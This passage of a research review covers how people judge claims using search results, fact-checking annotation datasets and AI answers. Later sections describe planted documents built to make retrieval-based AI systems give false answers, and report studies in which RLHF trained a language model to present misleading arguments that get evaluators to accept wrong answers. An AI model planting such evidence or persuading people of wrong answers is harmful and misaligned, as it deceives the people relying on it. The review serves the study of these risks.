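| Study | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true | Change in discernment | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Different people, new articles | +5.7 points | +7.2 points | +1.5 points | 3 |
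| 2. Same people before and after | +7.1 points | +2.1 points | −5.0 points | 2 |
| 3. Same articles, months later | +6.6 points | +4.7 points | −1.9 points | 2 |
| 4. COVID-19 articles | +6.7 points | +3.0 points | −3.7 points | 4 |
| 5. Different people, tracked searches | +10.7 points | +15.0 points | +4.3 points | 6 |

Of the changes in discernment, the ability to tell true from false, only the fall in study 2 is more than twice its standard error. In the two studies that randomly assigned people to search or not, discernment rose slightly, by amounts that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that people became worse at telling true from false is much weaker than the clearest finding, that they became more willing to accept articles in general, as they did when shown photographs and descriptions that proved nothing.

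Searching raised belief in true articles from low-quality sites by 10.5, 8.1, 11.5, 8.5 and 23 points in the five studies, always more than it raised belief in false articles. Most of the false articles probably also came from low-quality sites. If so, searching slightly improved people's ability to tell true stories from false ones on those sites. Belief in true articles from mainstream sites changed much less and fell by 2.4 points in study 2, although that fall could be due to chance. Between 65% and 80% of people believed those articles without searching, which left less room for an increase.

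Searching leads people to accept more true articles and more false ones, so whether it does more good than harm depends on what they check. In the project's first months, the fact-checkers labelled 102 articles true and 37 false or misleading. With that mix and the effects from study 1, a person who searched on 100 articles would accept about five more true ones and between one and two more false ones. Someone who searches only when a story looks suspicious would probably check a larger share of false articles. Aslett and colleagues argue that media-literacy programmes should give particular weight to the rise in false beliefs, because these programmes recommend searching as a way to reduce such beliefs.

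*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* also reports that encouraging people to search increased belief in both true and false news. The paper comes from the same research group, so it is not an independent replication. Giving people the full article instead of only the headline and opening lines did improve their judgment.

*Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news* (Bouleimen, Luceri and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to an independent check. It analysed 581 judgments from 183 students in Italy and Switzerland who rated news items before and after searching. The share who rated true items as likely to be accurate rose from about 19% to 88%. Ratings of false items, such as a story about coconut oil as a defence against COVID-19, didn't change significantly (p = 0.79).

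Searching thus greatly improved these students' ability to tell true stories from false ones, but only by confirming the true ones. One of the true stories, about prisoners tormented with the children's song "Baby Shark", was so strange that few people would believe it without checking. The study used only three true and three false stories, and it had no group that rated them twice without searching. On average, only 39% of the students who did a task searched as instructed, and the analysis left out the rest.

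### Searches that corrected a false belief

Searching reduced false beliefs in two experiments in Japan, reported in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* (Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki, 2021). The experiments used the false claim that Zainichi Koreans, long-term Korean residents of Japan, make up more than 20% of the people on welfare. The true figure was about 1.7%. In the first experiment, 257 people searched for evidence on this claim, while a control group of 253 searched for evidence on a claim about online shopping. Afterwards, 25.6% of the first group believed the welfare claim, compared with 37.9% of the control group.

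The second experiment, with 2,189 participants, also tested whether people's goals mattered. One search group had the original instructions, another had to look for accurate information whatever their own opinion, and a third had to look for information they agreed with. Belief was 42.6% in the control group, 35.7% in the group with the original instructions, 32.6% among people told to look for accurate information, and 27.9% among those told to look for information they agreed with. The researchers had expected confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept evidence for what one already believes, to have the opposite effect.

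Searching changed belief the most among people who disliked South Korea and so were more inclined to believe the claim. In the first experiment, it cut belief in this group from about 50% to 26%. Among people who felt more warmly towards the country, belief was around 24% whether or not they searched. Searching also made participants feel slightly colder towards Koreans, possibly because they read hostile pages while looking for the correct figure.

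Kobayashi and colleagues tested only one false claim and no true ones, so their experiments don't measure how well people tell true claims from false ones. Participants could have become more sceptical of any claim they looked up. That seems unlikely to explain the whole result, since most named a neutral, factual website as their most useful source, but only a comparison with true claims could rule it out.

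A study of COVID-19 videos in Switzerland also found that searching reduced trust in false material. Kessler and Humprecht (2023), in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, showed each of 105 people one of three misleading videos about vaccination and then let them search for as long as they wanted. Their credibility ratings fell from 2.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale for the videos' content, and from 2.3 to 1.9 for the speakers.

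Eye-tracking equipment recorded which pages participants read. About 8% of the pages contained completely false information and about 8% contained half-truths; some contained both. More than 40% of the queries about vaccination were negative, such as those about deaths or side effects, but the pages people read were mostly neutral or favourable. On this heavily covered subject, negative queries didn't necessarily lead to data voids.

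This evidence is weaker than that from the Japanese experiments because everyone searched, so there was no comparison group that didn't. Participants might have trusted the videos less after reflection even without searching, or they might have guessed what the researchers were looking for. They also started out sceptical, and 87% of them were vaccinated.

### Why searching helped with some claims and not others

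The age of the claim doesn't explain the difference. The Japanese welfare claim had been circulating for years and government statistics contradicted it, whereas a new false story may spread before anyone has refuted it. But in study 3, Aslett and colleagues found almost the same effect months after publication as in the first two days. Heavy news coverage doesn't explain the difference either, because searching increased belief in false articles about COVID-19 in study 4.

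The effort people put into searching may have mattered more. The Japanese participants could not answer until five minutes had passed, and the Swiss participants searched for an average of 17 minutes and made about six queries, while people in study 5 typically made one or two. Elsweiler and colleagues found that better results tended to appear later in a search, though the correlation was weak (0.15). People who stopped after one query could have missed a page that would have changed their mind.

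The claims also differed. One official figure is enough to refute the claim that Koreans make up more than 20% of welfare recipients. A misleading article, like the false claim about the invasion of Iceland, may consist mostly of true details that a search will confirm. This would also be consistent with the weaker effect on articles that fact-checkers agreed were false, if the central claim of those articles was plainly wrong.

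No experiment has varied effort and the type of claim together, so neither explanation is certain. A good test would present the same false claims both as single checkable statements and as full articles, and would require half the participants to search for a minimum time.

### Giving people good or bad results at random

A laboratory experiment in Canada provides the strongest evidence that the quality of search results affects people's verdicts on claims. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (2017), Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues asked 60 students whether ten medical treatments worked. Reviews of clinical evidence showed that five were effective, such as melatonin for jet lag, and five were not, such as cinnamon for diabetes.

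For eight of the treatments, each student saw a page of ten search results. In half of these cases, eight results supported the correct answer and two the wrong one, and in the other half the proportions were reversed. Students could open the results but could not search again. For the remaining two treatments, they had no results. Students answered "helps", "does not help" or "inconclusive" for each treatment. The conditions rotated so that each treatment appeared in all of them.

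| Correct verdicts | No results | Mostly wrong results | Mostly right results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments that work | 48% | 37% | 73% |
| Treatments that don't work | 38% | 10% | 56% |
| All treatments | 43% | 23% | 65% |

Because Pogacar and colleagues controlled the results, sceptical students could not get better evidence by writing better queries. The fall in correct verdicts from 43% to 23% is therefore good evidence that misleading results can leave people worse off than no results. The harm was greatest for treatments that don't work, for which students shown mostly wrong results gave the correct verdict only one time in ten. Half of the students without results correctly said that cinnamon didn't help, but none of those shown mostly wrong results did.

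With mostly wrong search results, students were less accurate mainly because they chose the opposite of the truth more often. They did so in about 38% of cases, compared with 20% without results and about 10% with mostly right ones. The share who answered "inconclusive" was similar without results (37%) and with mostly wrong ones (39%). These answers always counted as errors, although "inconclusive" is a reasonable response when the sources on a page disagree.

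When shown wrong results, students who said they knew a treatment well answered correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, but even they did no better than people who saw no results. The order of the results may also have mattered. When most results were right, accuracy was 70% with a correct result at the top and 59% when the first two were wrong, though this difference could be chance. When most results were wrong, accuracy was 23% in either order.

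Eight misleading results out of ten is far more than the 10% that marked poor results in study 5, but it is plausible for medical questions. Earlier research cited by Pogacar and colleagues found that about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results on treatments reported that the treatment helped. If a treatment doesn't work, an ordinary page of results could therefore be about as misleading as the worst pages in the experiment.

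The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of off-topic results. For some treatments, the researchers couldn't find eight pages stating that the treatment didn't work, so they used pages about its side effects or possible harms instead. A page about side effects doesn't show whether a treatment works, but it may still lead readers to answer "does not help". Some students may therefore have reached the correct verdict because of evidence that didn't support it.

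### Search results beside an AI's answer

Search results can also help people catch mistakes in AI answers, at least when the results are good. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 560 Americans answers to questions such as what happens if you swallow gum. Language models had written a correct answer to each question, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw three fixed Google results for each question (static search). A third group ran the search themselves (dynamic search).

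| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | No results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Subtly wrong answers | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Obviously wrong answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

People rated correct answers 0.32 points higher than subtly wrong ones when they had no search results, 0.62 points higher with fixed results and 0.74 points higher when they searched for themselves. Unlike the people who searched about news articles, these participants became more sceptical of false material without losing trust in correct answers. They still rated the subtly wrong answers above the midpoint of the scale.

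Nahar and colleagues randomly assigned whether people saw search results and who ran the search, but not how good the results were. In both search groups, about 91% of the sets of results contained at least one correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that mostly good results help, but not what effect irrelevant or misleading ones would have. The researchers suggest testing that next.

People who ran their own search were more confident in their ratings of correct answers and trusted those answers more, although they saw results of the same quality as the other group. They were also slightly more confident in their ratings of subtly wrong answers, but that difference could be due to chance. They did little to choose their own evidence, since 97% of the queries they ran were already typed into the search box. Clicking the button and looking through the results may have been enough to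 make the evidence more convincing.

The wording of those queries may help explain why the results were so good. The search box contained the user's question, not the AI's answer, so a false detail in the answer couldn't affect what the search engine found. The questions were also about common misconceptions, which reliable websites have often discussed. The experiment doesn't show what people would find if they pasted a chatbot's invented sentence into a search engine, which is closer to searching for a false headline.

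## What annotation records show about recognising insufficient evidence

Most of the experiments so far recorded whether people reached the right verdict, but few asked whether the evidence was enough to reach one. Researchers who build datasets for automatic fact-checking do ask this, often about thousands of claims. Each entry usually has a claim, the text that settles it and a label, and engineers use the entries to train and test software. People called annotators choose the text and the label, and they also record when the evidence doesn't settle a claim. Nobody collected these judgments to study how people read, but there are far more of them than the experiments produced.

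### What "not enough information" means

The best-known of these datasets is *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), with 185,445 claims. Annotators turned sentences from the opening sections of popular Wikipedia pages into short claims and altered many of these, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. In a separate step, annotators who knew which page a claim came from, but not which sentence, labelled it "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also selected the sentences that justified the verdict. They were asked to imagine having only those sentences and to decide whether they would still have strong reason to believe or reject the claim.

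FEVER's annotators chose "not enough info" if nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim. A verifier with a few retrieved passages has to judge whether those passages are enough. If the verifier has only a cast list, the right label for the claim that Alicia Vikander isn't Swedish is "not enough info", but under FEVER's rules the claim is refuted, because Wikipedia gives her nationality elsewhere.

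FEVER has no passages attached to its "not enough info" claims, so it has no record of anyone reading a related passage and finding it insufficient. To train their software, Thorne and colleagues created examples of insufficient evidence by pairing claims with a sentence from the most similar page or a random sentence from Wikipedia.

The annotators' searches were too limited to establish that nothing in Wikipedia could settle a claim. The researchers advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. The screen showed only the opening sections of the claim's main page and of the pages linked from it, unless they added other pages. For 1% of the data, expert annotators searched for every usable sentence with no suggested time limit. The regular annotators had found 72% of these sentences. Many of the sentences they missed were redundant, though. For the claim that Akshay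 Kumar is an actor, one expert added 34 sentences, mostly from lists of his films.

Mohr, Wührl and Klinger (2022) had crowdworkers with a background in biology or medicine label the 300 tweets about COVID-19 in the CoVERT dataset. Each worker searched Google for a source and chose "not enough information" if they had found none after two minutes, so the label depends on what each person's search turned up.

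AmbiFC is closer to the verifier's situation. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version. Crowdworkers rewrote people's yes-or-no search queries as claims, such as "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild". Other crowdworkers read a passage of fewer than 20 sentences from a Wikipedia page and judged whether it supported the claim, refuted it or did neither ("neutral"). A "neutral" verdict applies only to the passage they read, and another section of the same page might settle the claim.

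### Where annotators disagree

Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between annotators was higher for FEVER (kappa = 0.68, based on 7,506 claims that five people each labelled) than for AmbiFC (kappa = 0.36). Most of AmbiFC's disagreements were about whether a section was evidence at all, and relatively few were about whether it supported or refuted the claim.

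| Labels in conflict | Disagreements | Share of the total | Share expected from random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and neutral | 20,366 | 54% | 60% |
| Refuted and neutral | 10,778 | 29% | 28% |
| Supported and refuted | 6,248 | 17% | 12% |

The size of the first group is only weak evidence that people often see support where there is none, because random labels would produce much the same pattern. In the final dataset, about 26% of sections were supporting, 12% refuting and 62% neutral. If two people picked labels at random with those frequencies, one would choose "supported" and the other "neutral" in 2 × 0.26 × 0.62, or 32%, of cases. Those cases would make up 60% of their disagreements.

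The calculation is rough because the frequencies come from labels assigned after a statistical model resolved the disagreements. Still, the counts give no reason to think people imagine support more readily than refutation, and they don't show who was right when one person chose "supported" and another "neutral".

In CoVERT, where kappa was 0.44, annotators again disagreed most often between "supports" and "not enough information" (55 cases). They disagreed between "supports" and "refutes" in 42 cases, and between "refutes" and "not enough information" in 29. The final labels were 198 supported tweets, 66 refuted tweets and 36 with not enough information. Relative to these totals, annotators disagreed about whether there was enough evidence more often for refuted tweets than for supported ones.

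Many of the disagreements in CoVERT probably arose because annotators found different sources, rather than because they interpreted the same source differently. Two or more annotators linked to the same source for only 78 of the 300 tweets. Mohr and colleagues found five cases in which annotators interpreted the same source differently. In one, an annotator concluded from a page about hearing that COVID-19 can cause hearing impairment, tinnitus and dizziness, while another concluded from the same page that it can't. Annotators who chose "not enough information" gave no source, so we can't tell from the data how often they judged a page insufficient when another annotator accepted it.

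### Over-reading or a vague boundary

The procedure used to build *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) gives better evidence on whether people draw conclusions that their evidence doesn't support. The dataset contains 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. For each claim, one annotator read the fact-checker's article, gathered evidence from the web in the form of questions and answers, and gave a verdict. Another annotator, who had not seen the article, gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the researchers discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed. About 27% of the claims in the dataset needed the second round.

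According to the guidelines, the first annotator often reached a definite verdict where the second chose "not enough evidence". The guidelines list three possible reasons: the first annotator forgot to record some of the evidence, relied on something in the article, or overestimated the strength of the evidence. They give no figures for these reasons, so overestimation may account for only a small part of the 27%. But the first annotator knew the fact-checker's conclusion, which may have made gaps in the recorded evidence harder to notice.

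FEVER contains a similar mistake. When its makers checked 227 entries, they found problems in about 20. Only four of these had the wrong label, and most of the others had the right label but too little evidence. Annotators may have filled some of the gaps with background knowledge. For the claim "David Beckham was with United", an annotator who knows that Beckham is a footballer could easily accept a sentence about his debut for Manchester United, although "United" could also mean another club or an airline. A verifier who already believes an AI's answer might fill gaps in the same way, though neither dataset tests this.

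Annotation guidelines also provide good evidence that the boundary between insufficient and refuting evidence is vague. The guidelines for FEVER and AVeriTeC both discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian", but with opposite conclusions. In FEVER, a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer is not enough to refute the claim, because people can hold two citizenships. AVeriTeC's guidelines allow "refuted", because so much information about her is available and none of it connects her to Canada.

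AVeriTeC's reasoning is a sound version of the argument from ignorance. Its guidelines recommend "not enough evidence" for the claim that Kenya's COVID-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. The annotator found no earlier one, but records of one might not be online. A careful person could therefore give different verdicts on the same facts, depending on the instructions and how much they expect a search to find. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a dataset of checked AI answers, similarly warns that refuting evidence can be hard to tell from irrelevant evidence.

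Annotators often know when a case is borderline. *VeriTrail* (2025) reports that agreement in AmbiFC, measured by alpha (a statistic similar to kappa), was 0.55 on cases where annotators were more certain and 0.21 where they were less certain. In *VeriTrail*'s own annotations, which compared claims with a set of articles, alpha fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one person reported being unsure. Annotators' doubts would be a poorer guide to where they disagree if they were simply overconfident about thin evidence.

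In AmbiFC, 11% of the supporting sections and 23% of the refuting ones contained both supporting and refuting sentences. A retriever that returned only one of those sentences could mislead the reader about a claim that the full section settles.

When annotators already knew the answer, as in AVeriTeC, the better explanation seems to be that they read too much into the evidence. Vagueness probably explains more of the disagreement in AmbiFC, where annotators had only a section of text and a stranger's loosely worded question.

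### Removing details from the evidence

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) took claims with complete evidence from FEVER and two similar datasets, then deleted either a whole sentence or a smaller part of one from the evidence. The smaller parts were prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses, dates, numbers, adverbs, adjectives and nouns that modify other nouns. Three crowdworkers then judged whether the remaining text was enough to check the claim. The resulting dataset is called SufficientFacts.

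The importance of a deleted detail depends on the claim. Without the clause "which existed from 1945 to 1976", a sentence about North Vietnam can't refute the claim that the country lasted until 1978. If "heavily" is deleted from a sentence about a writer who "heavily revised" a screenplay, the sentence still shows that he revised it, but not how much. By contrast, the length of Efraim Diveroli's prison term doesn't matter if the claim is only that he was sentenced to federal prison.

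The crowdworkers judged the evidence insufficient in 2,225 of 3,000 cases. They judged it sufficient in the rest, either because the deleted part was irrelevant (692 cases) or because the remaining text repeated the information (83 cases). Deleting a whole sentence left insufficient evidence in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for smaller parts. These shares don't indicate how often such gaps matter in ordinary text, because the researchers chose the cases according to how three language models had responded to them.

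Agreement between crowdworkers was higher than for FEVER, with a kappa of 0.81, but their task was easier than a verifier's in one way. Crowdworkers who found the evidence sufficient also had to choose whether the deleted text was irrelevant or repeated elsewhere, so they needed to know what had been deleted. A verifier has to notice that something is missing without being told. The result is good evidence that people can judge whether a known gap matters, but not that they will find the gap themselves.

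Before starting, the crowdworkers had to pass a test with nine examples. Atanasova and colleagues concluded from the workers' mistakes that one of the main difficulties was setting aside common knowledge and assumptions. This fits the Beckham example, where the reader supplies the missing fact without noticing.

The study tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are now mainly of historical interest. They detected only 21% of the gaps left by missing adverbs and 63% of those left by missing dates. People judged the evidence insufficient in 430 of 1,000 cases where all three models had classified it as sufficient.

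### Related passages that don't settle the claim

In FEVER, software chose the insufficient passages, which were sentences, while those in SufficientFacts were damaged versions of good evidence. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, studied how much the choice of insufficient passage matters. Some datasets use a blank or an unrelated passage, while others use a passage that shares many words with the claim, or sentences from a relevant document that don't settle whether the claim is true.

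A language model trained with blanks as its examples of insufficient evidence recognised every blank as insufficient, but none of 54 related passages that people had confirmed to be insufficient. People are unlikely to fail so completely, but experiments on them can also use insufficient evidence that is too easy to recognise. A passage chosen at random tests whether readers notice a change of subject, which is much easier than noticing a missing fact.

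To check the harder examples, two annotators independently read 250 scientific claims, each paired with related text that researchers had collected as insufficient evidence. They labelled each text as insufficient, supporting, contradicting, ambiguous or unreadable, and chose the same label in 94.4% of cases. After discussing their differences, they concluded that 10.8% of the passages settled the claim, about half by supporting it and half by refuting it.

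The annotators agreed on 94.4% of the passages, partly because nearly all the passages were insufficient. Kappa was 0.73, which implies that they would have agreed about 79% of the time by chance. They disagreed on 13 of the 35 passages that at least one of them thought were something other than insufficient.

The annotators also recorded why a passage was insufficient, for example because it was unrelated, shared only a broad topic with the claim, narrowly missed the point or settled only part of the claim. They agreed on the reason for only 54.9% of the 215 passages that both considered insufficient (kappa 0.36). They agreed 93% of the time on whether a passage was a hard or an easy example.

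An experimenter comparing how different kinds of insufficient passage affect verifiers would therefore need several people to sort the passages by kind first, and might have to discard many of the passages.

### Careful annotators and true-or-false crowdworkers

*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) studied judgements of whether evidence was sufficient, in a setting close to checking a chatbot. Three annotators compared claims from AI-written text with up to ten Google results and labelled each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "inconclusive". All three judged 50 of the claims, and they agreed unanimously on about 82% of these. Disagreements came from misread names, ambiguous wording, long claims, and evidence that supported a claim only indirectly.

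| Dataset or study | What people judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | Evidence with a known part removed | 0.81 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Scientific claims and related text | 0.73 |
| Song and colleagues | AI-written claims and search results | 0.73 |
| FEVER | Invented claims and Wikipedia | 0.68 |
| AVeriTeC | Real claims, with evidence gathered again from the web | 0.50 |
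| CoVERT | Tweets and each person's own search | 0.44 |
| AmbiFC | Search questions and Wikipedia sections | 0.36 |

The studies used slightly different versions of kappa and had different mixes of labels, so small differences between their kappa scores mean little. Agreement was generally higher when everyone read the same evidence, but AmbiFC is a clear exception, probably because ordinary questions leave out so many details. For example, whether the legal drinking age is 18 depends on the country.

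Many of these annotators were crowdworkers, like the people in the experiments by Goyal's and Si's teams, but their task and preparation were the main differences. The crowdworkers behind AmbiFC and SufficientFacts had to pass a test and were told not to use outside knowledge. They could record that the evidence was insufficient, and they had no AI accuracy figure to rely on. Goyal's participants could only accept or reject each answer, so some of those who accepted a wrong one may have noticed that the evidence was insufficient and guessed.

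High agreement doesn't mean that annotators would have noticed gaps without being asked about them. It also doesn't mean that their judgments were accurate, because SufficientFacts used the majority vote as the correct label. If all three annotators overlooked a gap, their judgment would count as correct.

A third label probably helps, as "can't decide" seemed to in the experiment by Alt and colleagues, but it isn't enough alone. In the study by Pogacar and colleagues, students judging medical treatments could answer "inconclusive", but search results that were mostly wrong still misled them. Their evidence was misleading rather than incomplete, and a reader who finds eight pages that agree has little reason to think anything is missing.

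The third label, for inconclusive evidence, may often be the right one for claims in AI answers. Song and colleagues' annotators found the evidence inconclusive for 135 of 320 claims (42%) and found that it contradicted only nine. People who could answer only "true" or "false" would have had to guess on those 135. Reading further would seldom have helped. When the researchers examined 15 of the inconclusive claims themselves, two were too vague to check and one could be confirmed from the full web page. For the other 12, more searching turned up evidence against only one, and that evidence was weak.

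## Tests with deliberately misleading evidence

A retriever that misses a passage by accident may make a wrong answer look better or worse. Other processes tend to make wrong answers look better. An outsider can publish pages to lead readers to a wrong verdict, and may plant phrases that steer searchers into a data void. A company can also train a model on human approval, which favours evidence that gets people to accept the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

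The outsider often has something to sell. Pogacar and colleagues describe the case of Wei Zexi, a Chinese student with a rare cancer, who apparently found an experimental treatment through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. His family reportedly paid 200,000 yuan, about $30,000. The treatment didn't help, and he learned before his death in 2016 that no scientific evidence supported it.

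A supporting passage is also weaker evidence when someone has selected it to defend an answer. Suppose that a random sentence from a long story seems to support an answer 20% of the time if the answer is correct and 5% of the time if it is wrong. If a verifier picks one sentence at random and it seems to support the answer, the likelihood ratio is 4, which raises belief in the answer from 50% to 80%. But someone defending the answer can look through 100 sentences and show only the best. If the sentences are independent, the chance of finding at least one that seems to support a wrong answer is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. For a correct answer it is practically 100%. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the verifier should stay at about 50%, even though the quotation is genuine.

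### Spotting a planted document

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, asked ten annotators with experience in language-processing research to rate 600 documents. A quarter were ordinary documents, and the rest were three kinds of planted document, all designed to be retrieved by an AI system. Two of the three kinds were also designed to make the system give a false answer. The annotators rated each document's fluency, coherence, apparent plausibility and suspiciousness from 1 to 5. A document counted as flagged if its combined suspiciousness rating was at least 4.

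| Type of document | Flagged | Average suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3% | 1.42 |
| Planted, fluent | 14.7% | 1.94 |
| Planted, older and clumsier | 56.7% | 3.58 |
| Planted, least fluent | 83.3% | 4.24 |

The difference between ordinary and fluent planted documents was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064). Qian warns that this doesn't prove the two are indistinguishable, and that a larger sample might reveal a difference. A real difference seems likely, because the fluent planted documents scored worse than ordinary ones on all four scales. The underlying counts, 22 and 11 out of 150, are compatible with a gap of zero to about 14 percentage points.

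Even if the difference is real, it would hardly help a verifier. Suppose that one passage in ten is planted and fluent. At these rates, only 18% of the passages flagged as suspicious would be planted. A verifier who discarded them all would lose more than four good passages for each planted one removed, and would still keep 85% of the planted ones. If the planted passages were of the older, clumsier kind, 46% of the flagged passages would be planted.

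The annotators judged how suspicious a document seemed, not whether it was true, and the plausibility scale measured only whether the text read like fact. Their job was also to look for something odd, and most had more relevant training than an ordinary verifier, who may be less alert. However, a verifier checking a specific claim could compare a planted passage with the others on the page and might notice a contradiction even if the passage's style raised no suspicion.

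### Verdicts after reading generated evidence

Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection*, came closer to measuring the effect on verdicts. They studied genuine photographs paired with captions that belong to other events, such as a photograph of the tennis player Tim Henman at a funeral with a caption about the politician Nick Clegg campaigning in Oldham. They used AI models to generate text based on such captions and to produce altered versions of the photographs, and mixed both with evidence from the web.

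Most of the paper tests software, but 20 people also judged ten false claims before and after reading the generated evidence. Of the verdicts that were correct at first, 41.84% became wrong.

Yan and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed after people read only clean evidence, or how many wrong verdicts became correct. All ten claims were false, so the results can't distinguish people who were misled by the evidence from people who became more willing to accept any claim. Some of the generated text also wasn't misleading, because it only described the caption's subject or argued against the caption. The 42% therefore suggests that generated evidence can change people's minds, but it doesn't measure how much harm a misleading passage does.

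These participants recognised only 29.83% of the generated texts as AI-generated, compared with 73.79% of the generated images. The paper doesn't give the share of genuine texts that they wrongly attributed to AI, so it isn't clear whether they could tell the two apart. Recognising AI-written text also wouldn't show whether a claim is true, since such text can be accurate.

None of the experiments described here directly measures how a planted passage changes people's verdicts. Qian measured suspicion rather than verdicts, and Yan and colleagues had no comparison group for the verdicts they collected. A direct test would give all participants the same claims, some true and some false, add a planted passage to the evidence for a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' verdicts.

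### One false page or eight

The number of misleading pages may matter more than how well each one is written. In *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2023) showed 3,196 Americans imitation search pages with ten results for a question about COVID-19. For some participants, one of the top three results was false. The other nine agreed with the scientific consensus and came from established medical websites.

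In three preregistered experiments with consistent findings, people trusted a false search result far less than accurate ones, even when it ranked highly. The false result didn't reduce their trust in the accurate results below it. Ranking a result higher brought it more clicks but no more trust. These experiments are the most encouraging evidence on whether people notice misleading material.

A general warning about unreliable sources lowered trust in the accurate results but not in the false one. Telling verifiers that someone may have planted a page could therefore make them reject good evidence without helping them identify the planted page.

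The students in the experiment by Pogacar and colleagues did much worse, but eight of their ten results were wrong, which made the truth look like the exception. Readers who see one wrong page among nine reliable ones can notice that it disagrees with the rest. The false COVID-19 results may also have been easier to recognise because the news had covered the subject heavily. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured trust in individual results, so their experiments don't show what people concluded about the question itself.

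The last page a person reads may influence their verdict more than the first. Abualsaud and Smucker (2019), in *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions*, reanalysed the clicks from the experiment by Pogacar and colleagues. When most results were wrong, students whose last click was on a correct page reached the right verdict 41% of the time, compared with 18% for those whose last click was on a wrong page. The gap was smaller for the first click (29% against 21%). The students chose the order of their clicks, though, so a student who already believed in a treatment may have stopped at the first page that agreed.

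### Mixed evidence for models and for people

Researchers have tested mixtures of good and deliberately bad evidence more thoroughly on language models than on people. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models documents to use in answering 49 health questions. Assessors had rated some documents as helpful and others as harmful, and a third group consisted of AI-written documents meant to mislead.

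The misleading documents made the models' answers agree with the medical consensus much less often. When the evidence also included helpful documents, the misleading ones had little effect. One test copied the eight-to-two mixtures that Pogacar and colleagues had given to people.

A few good pages did not protect the students in the same way. With two correct results out of ten, they were less accurate than with no results. The models may have had an advantage in what they already knew. Without any documents, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 88.9% of the neutrally worded questions in one of the two sets, though the questions and answer options differed from the students'. A reader who already knows the answer can use a single good page to confirm it, while one who doesn't may count how many pages support each answer.

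Models can also lose accuracy when most of the evidence is good. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that the accuracy of two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, began to fall when only a small part of the text was misleading. That test used few questions and artificial documents. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, the accuracy of two automatic detectors fell by 5 and 8 percentage points when a quarter of the evidence was AI-generated.

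### Selection without intent

A model can learn to present misleading evidence without anyone intending it. This can happen through a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the training strengthens whatever made those answers convincing.

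An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a model supports half of its wrong answers with a vague argument and half with a quotation, and people accept 40% of the first kind and 70% of the second. In a simplified form of training, each round multiplies each style's share by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After one round, 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or 64%, of the wrong answers come with a quotation. After five rounds, 94% do, and people accept about 68% of the wrong answers, up from 55% before training. This happens without any gain in the model's accuracy or any plan to deceive, because training favors the style that people accept more often.

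People often approve of answers for reasons other than correctness. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers from systems that use retrieved text. One answer in each pair was objectively better, but many participants preferred the worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

### Three minutes to check a long story

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the main human experiment on this kind of selection. The researchers took questions about long texts from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY and reduced each to two possible answers. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. The researchers compared the model's output before and after RLHF.

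The 35 evaluators were experienced readers and native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The researchers had hired 45 but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. Each evaluator saw the question, the two options, the model's argument and the full text, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. Evaluators didn't know whether an argument came from the model before or after training.

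The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. To read one in full within three minutes, an evaluator would have to read more than 1,200 words a minute, about five times the usual rate. The evaluators therefore had enough evidence but had to choose which parts to read, and the model's argument was the obvious guide to where to look.

The researchers trained the model with two rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about such texts. The other came from a general reward model trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots.

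| Reward | Errors before training | Errors after training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
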